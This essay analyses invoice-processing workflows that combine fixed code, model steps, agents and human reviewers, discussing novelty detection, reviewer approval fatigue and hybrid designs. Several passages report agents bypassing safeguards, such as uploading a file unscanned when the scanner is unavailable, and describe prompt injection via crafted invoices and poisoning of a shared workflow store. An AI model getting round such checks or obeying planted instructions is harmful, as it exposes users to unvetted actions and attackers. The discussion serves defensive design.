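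The table leaves out false alarms. If the check also flags 5% of the planned invoices, the clerk receives another 485, and two of every three referrals are planned invoices. At five minutes each, the 725 referrals take about 60 hours. That is far less than the 830 hours needed to read all 10,000 invoices, but the company has to compare it with the cost of the 228 errors avoided. If the check flagged 20% of planned invoices, the clerk would receive nearly 2,200 referrals, and the workflow might no longer be worthwhile.

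### Why novelty is hard to detect

Catching 80% of novel inputs is harder than it sounds. Some are easy to detect, such as a document with no order number, but the dangerous ones satisfy every condition the designers wrote. Adding more conditions helps only if somebody thinks of the right one.

An alternative is to ask the model how confident it is and refer the cases where its confidence is low. The best discrimination score among the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested was 0.75, which means that, given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the agent is more confident in the right one three times out of four. Suppose a check could separate planned from novel invoices equally well, and its scores for each group followed a bell curve of the same width. To catch 80% of the novel invoices, it would have to flag about 45% of the planned ones, or some 4,400 documents. Catching the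 same share while flagging only 5% of the planned ones would require a discrimination score of about 0.96.

A model may be most confident about inputs it has misunderstood, such as the credit note, and its instructions can make this worse. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that omit an unexpected hazard when their task directs them to look for something else, even though they could otherwise have reported it. A step that extracts four fields is unlikely to mention returned goods. A separate call that gets the whole document and an open question, such as whether anything about it is unusual, might do better, though it would also flag many harmless things.

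Such a check is also hard to test, because once its designers have collected a set of novel invoices, they know about them and will provide for them. They can roughly estimate how well it catches novel invoices by leaving out a category on purpose. For example, they could build the check without any credit notes and see whether it flags them. The estimate will probably be too high if the categories they can think of are easier to spot than the ones they can't.

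### The clerk who sees only the hard cases

The table also assumed that the clerk gets every referred invoice right. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave reasons to doubt such assumptions. She was writing about people who supervise automated factories and aircraft and take over when something goes wrong. She observed that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the job as possible, but leave the operator to do whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator may end up with an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks and little support for doing them.

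Operators also lose the skills they need to take over, because skills fade without use and knowledge is harder to recall when it is rarely used. Yet they take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal running. The first operators of an automated plant still had the skills they had learned by running it manually, but Bainbridge thought later generations might not. In the invoice company, a clerk who used to process every invoice knows how each supplier normally bills and may notice that a second bill for the same order is odd. A clerk who has seen only the invoices referred for review has much less to compare it with.

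Watching for errors is no easier than correcting them. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that monitoring has to be done by an automatic alarm, and that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. A model step that copes with worsening scans could likewise hide the problem until the model begins to guess.

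Her argument applies only partly to invoices. An operator in a power station may have seconds to respond, while a clerk can take a day to call the supplier. Bainbridge thought automatic shutdown was the straightforward answer where stopping is simple and cheap, and holding back a payment is usually both. Her point about the loss of skill still applies in full. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

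Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to language-model agents. An agent produces plans, tool requests and reasoning faster than anyone can review them, and it often asks its user to approve one action after another. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) likewise notes that someone can keep reviewing and approving an agent's work while paying it only superficial attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and some of its evidence is self-reported by users, but it fits the older research on vigilance.

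If the clerk approved half of the 240 referred invoices without really looking, and the workflow's proposed answers to them were wrong 95% of the time, another 114 errors would get through, for a total of 268 instead of 154. How invoices are presented to the clerk therefore matters a good deal. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The clerk should probably see the document and the supplier's history first, and the proposed payment afterwards.

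False alarms at least give the clerk practice, as Bainbridge noted of operators who deal with frequent alarms. A company could provide that practice more deliberately by sending the clerk a random sample of ordinary invoices to process from scratch. This would maintain the clerk's skill and let the company estimate how often the workflow is wrong on invoices it did not flag.

### A fixed path with an agent for exceptions

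The workflow could pass the flagged invoices to an agent loop instead of a clerk. With the same invented figures, the agent gets 30% of the 240 flagged invoices wrong, adding 72 errors for a total of 226. That is more than the 154 errors with a careful clerk, but fewer than the 268 with a careless one and far fewer than with either design alone. If the check also flagged 5% of the planned invoices, the agent's lower accuracy on those would add about 10 errors.

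*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) gives an example from cloud computing. A fixed procedure for setting up servers depended on certain components already existing, and it failed when they didn't. In a version that combined the procedure with a model, the model identified the missing components, and the system created them and finished the job. The failure was easy to detect, so the system could use it as the signal to call the model.

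An agent that handles exceptions works where the designers' precautions are weakest. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes a procedure that scans a file for problems and confirms authorisation before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, an agent might use another scanner or upload the file directly. The user gets the upload either way, but in the second case the file hasn't been scanned. To get a company's agent to read hidden instructions, an attacker only has to put them in an invoice that the fixed workflow can't process.

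In a safer version, the model suggests a solution and fixed code carries it out. *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) describes a tool that copies security fixes into older versions of the scripts used to build and test software. A rule-based engine makes the changes, but it declines a fix rather than guess where a new step belongs. When it declines, a model proposes the change in a restricted notation, and the engine applies it and runs the same checks it runs on its own changes. If the proposal fails, the model gets the specific reasons and tries again, for up to three rounds, after which the tool reports the case as unsolved.

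The reverse arrangement, in which cheap code runs first and a model serves as the fallback, depends on the code declining cases it can't handle. Kumar and colleagues replaced some of the model calls in their workflows with automatically written Python functions. When a function declined a case, the workflow called the model as before. If a function gave a wrong answer instead of declining, no later step could correct it, so the researchers kept only functions that rarely did this on held-out test cases.

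Malik's system at Microsoft moves work between agents and fixed workflows based on how past runs went. An agent investigates any new kind of network incident. It can read data freely but needs a person's approval to change anything. Software turns a successful investigation into a template. After at least ten successful runs with no safety violations, and with the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of them, the template can become a fixed procedure with a few model steps. After 50 more, if the model's classifications are at least 99% consistent, human-reviewed code can replace the remaining model steps.

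Over eight months, the share of incidents handled entirely by fixed code rose from zero to about 45%. Another 30% went to fixed procedures with model steps and 25% to agents. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. The system also moves procedures back from fixed code to versions with model steps. When a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, the fixed code failed, so the system switched to the version with model steps, which could read the new format. It restored the fixed code after a series of clean runs.

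Malik argues that each step towards fixed code preserves or improves safety, but the evidence is mostly that fixed code is more reproducible and easier to check in advance, which are benefits of knowing the steps. To be promoted, code must cover all the variation in inputs that the system has observed, and its acceptance tests come from past successful runs. Neither gives much assurance about inputs that have yet to occur. The firmware change was fortunate because it made the code fail outright. If the new format had put a different number in the expected position, the code might have kept running, and nothing in the account suggests that the system would have demoted it before a test or a safety check failed. Malik accepts that a pattern with too few observations can be promoted too early, and that results from one organisation may not hold elsewhere.

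### An agent that calls vetted workflows

*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store*, by Roxana Geambasu (Columbia University and Google) and five colleagues at Google, proposes that an agent receive the user's request and look for a tested workflow that can do the job instead of making up the steps itself. The paper's reason is that companies spend weeks designing, testing and attacking a new program before they release it, whereas an agent improvises one in seconds and runs it on the user's own email and bank account.

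The store would have three layers: a local agent on the user's device that matches requests to workflows, a shared repository of workflows, and a team of software-engineering agents that builds new ones, with people reviewing them where necessary. If a user asks to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended by email and no workflow fits, the local agent passes the request to the team. The team writes a more general workflow that connects a recommendation from an untrusted message to a booking site, so it can also serve someone who wants to book the hotel that Alice recommended over WhatsApp.

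Geambasu and colleagues want workflows to be robust, meaning reliable in normal use and secure under attack, and general, meaning able to handle a wide range of requests. These goals conflict. A program checked line by line is robust but handles few requests. Plain-English instructions can cover many more, but the model may not follow them. Intermediate options include programs with adjustable details, programs that call a model only for narrow jobs such as reading an email, and policies that require some actions to come before others but leave the rest open.

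The local agent faces a similar choice when no workflow fits. The strictest version waits for a new workflow or refuses the request. A looser version chains together workflows that the team has tested separately but perhaps never in that combination. The loosest version improvises at once while the team builds a workflow for next time, so the first user gets no more protection than before. Refusing a novel request would protect the user, but it is also the behaviour most likely to make people switch to a different assistant.

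The scheme depends on two hypotheses that the paper states but does not test. The first is that automated engineering, given enough time and computing power, can produce workflows that are more reliable and secure than improvised runs. Kumar and colleagues' results partly support this, but only for hand-tuned workflows on familiar kinds of input. The second is that enough users will make similar requests to spread the cost of building a workflow. Kumar and colleagues' workflows saved about one cent per case in model fees compared with the loop. At that rate, a workflow that cost $100 to build would need about 10,000 uses to recover that cost, unless it also prevented expensive mistakes.

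Geambasu and colleagues acknowledge that too little engineering would leave workflows no more robust than improvisation, and that too much would use more resources than reuse could save. Automated testing against attacks is limited by the attacks the system can generate. The team would also have to keep workflows up to date as outside services change, the kind of work that occupied DEC's staff for years. A shared store is a target for attackers, who might trick the team into building a workflow with a hidden flaw or get a fake workflow to appear in place of a trusted one.

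An agent that matches requests to workflows still has to recognise novel inputs. It must use a workflow only within its "tested envelope", the range of requests that the team has tried it on, and recognising a request outside that range is the same problem as recognising a novel invoice. The design has a security advantage, because the agent can choose the workflow from the user's own words before it reads anything a stranger wrote, but the novelty is often in what the stranger wrote. If a user says "Pay this invoice" and the document is a credit note, the agent would match the familiar request to the invoice workflow and pass it the credit note.

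### Limits on the result

Limits on permissions work in any of these designs. They contain an agent or an attacker, and they also help with ordinary novel inputs, because a limit can apply to the result regardless of how the input came about. Sonnet 5's pipelines stopped on repeated records because the database would not accept the same identifier twice, so nobody had to list the ways a record might be repeated.

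A similar rule in the payment tool could block any payment that would take the total paid for an order above the order's value. The company has already paid £1,200 for the order on the credit note, so the tool would block another £1,200 payment, whether the request came from the fixed workflow, an agent handling exceptions or an agent calling a stored workflow. The rule would also block payment of a duplicate invoice or a supplier's accidental second bill. It would miss a wrong amount within the order's value, and it would raise a false alarm whenever a supplier legitimately added a delivery charge.

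Geambasu and colleagues note that fixed policies are often too coarse for a personal assistant, which has to work in many settings. They also doubt limits that a model writes for each request, partly because users may ask for something unsafe, such as skipping a security check. Limits are easier to set for a system that does one job for one company, since the company's accountants already know what must never happen to an order. When the tool refuses the payment, the clerk receives a document that asks for money on an order the company has already paid in full, and so has a good reason to read all of it carefully.
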